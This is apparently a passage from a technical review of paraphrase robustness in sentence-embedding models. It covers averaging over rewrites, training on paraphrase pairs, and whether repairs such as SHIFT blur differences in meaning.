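| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| voyage-lite-02-instruct | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |

These scores are for the original benchmark sentences, so they don't show directly how much of a paraphrase loss averaging recovers. For comparison, Frank and Afli found in PTEB that paraphrasing lowers mxbai-embed-large-v1's STS score by about 5.1 points. Averaging over three paraphrases raises the model's score on the original sentences by half a point.

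Averaging also can't repair every kind of loss. If the published wording of a sentence were just one of many equivalent wordings, paraphrasing it would raise scores as often as it lowers them. Scores fell consistently in PTEB, so the original wordings are special in some way. Averaging can help if the paraphrases use words that the models represent less reliably, but it can't restore meaning lost in paraphrasing or the models' familiarity with the original wording. Consistent with this, Frank and Afli got the worst results from paraphrases alone and the best from a mix with 75% of the weight on the original.

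The rewriting model also has to be good enough. With all-mpnet-base-v2, paraphrases from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters lowered the score from 80.3 to 79.2, while those from a 14-billion-parameter version raised it to 80.8. In search, Frank and Afli found they had to rewrite both the queries and the documents, which takes a lot of computation for a large collection. Rewriting is also slow. Thirukovalluru and Dhingra report about 0.05 seconds per example for a simple embedding prompt and 1.8 seconds with eight rewrites, nearly all of it spent generating text. Rewriting a query once into standard English, as in the repairs for claim matching, takes less computation.

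### Training on reworded text

Developers can do the rewriting once, during training, by using paraphrases as positive pairs. *ParaNMT-50M* (2017) describes sentence embeddings trained on millions of paraphrases made by machine translation, which outperformed every system entered in the STS competitions. Current recipes use language models instead. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes rewriting queries together with their matching passages, and rewriting classification sentences while keeping their original labels. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a million Wikipedia sentences, each paired with an English–German–English backtranslation or a generated paraphrase.

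Myntti and colleagues spent only $10.22 generating 185,254 paraphrases for their experiments on instructions, and most of that money went on paraphrases for training.

Better scores after such training don't necessarily mean greater robustness, since fine-tuning for claim matching improved scores on clean claims even more than on claims with typos. To isolate the effect of training on paraphrases, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them, keep the amount of data equal, and test both versions on original and reworded texts. The distillation experiment in claim matching comes closest to this, and there distillation helped much more with Nigerian Pidgin than with typos or real messages. Training seems to help more with the kinds of rewording it includes than with rewording in general.

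### Whether the repairs blur differences in meaning

A repair could also work by making a model less sensitive to every change in a text, including an added "not". None of the experiments with LangSAE Editing, SHIFT, LaKDA and the two averaging methods tested small edits that change the meaning. Their search tests would reveal only severe damage, because a model can tell a passage about the Amazon from one about a dam without being sensitive to negation.

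For SHIFT, simple algebra rules out the worst case. If x and y are two documents in the same language, then

(x − αV_ℓ) − (y − αV_ℓ) = x − y

A sentence and its negation stay exactly as far apart as before, although their cosine similarity can change a little. Setting units of an autoencoder to zero can change the distance between texts, and two texts that differ mainly in the deleted units end up with nearly the same vector. The collapse at slightly lower thresholds shows that very active units also carry meaning.

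When Thirukovalluru and Dhingra averaged over eight rewrites, classification accuracy fell from 50.7 to 47.5 on emotions and from 74.9 to 71.6 on AmazonCounterfactual, while clustering, reranking and pair classification improved. They explain that rewrites often lose the aspect of the text that the label depends on. A review that says a jacket "would have been perfect with a hood" may be rewritten as a complaint about a missing hood, which is a faithful summary but no longer counterfactual.

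Carelessly reworded training pairs can do similar damage. One augmentation in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* creates a positive pair by swapping two random words in a sentence. This can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake", and the loss then trains the model to embed the two sentences close together. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* adds generated hard negatives, which train the model to separate such sentences if they include these reversals.

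Running the existing tests Sentence Smith and ALEE before and after each repair would take little work and would show whether the embeddings had lost only information about wording or language, or some of the meaning too. ALEE is especially suited to the language repairs because it relies on translations, so its results should stay the same or improve if an edit removes language identity without removing meaning.
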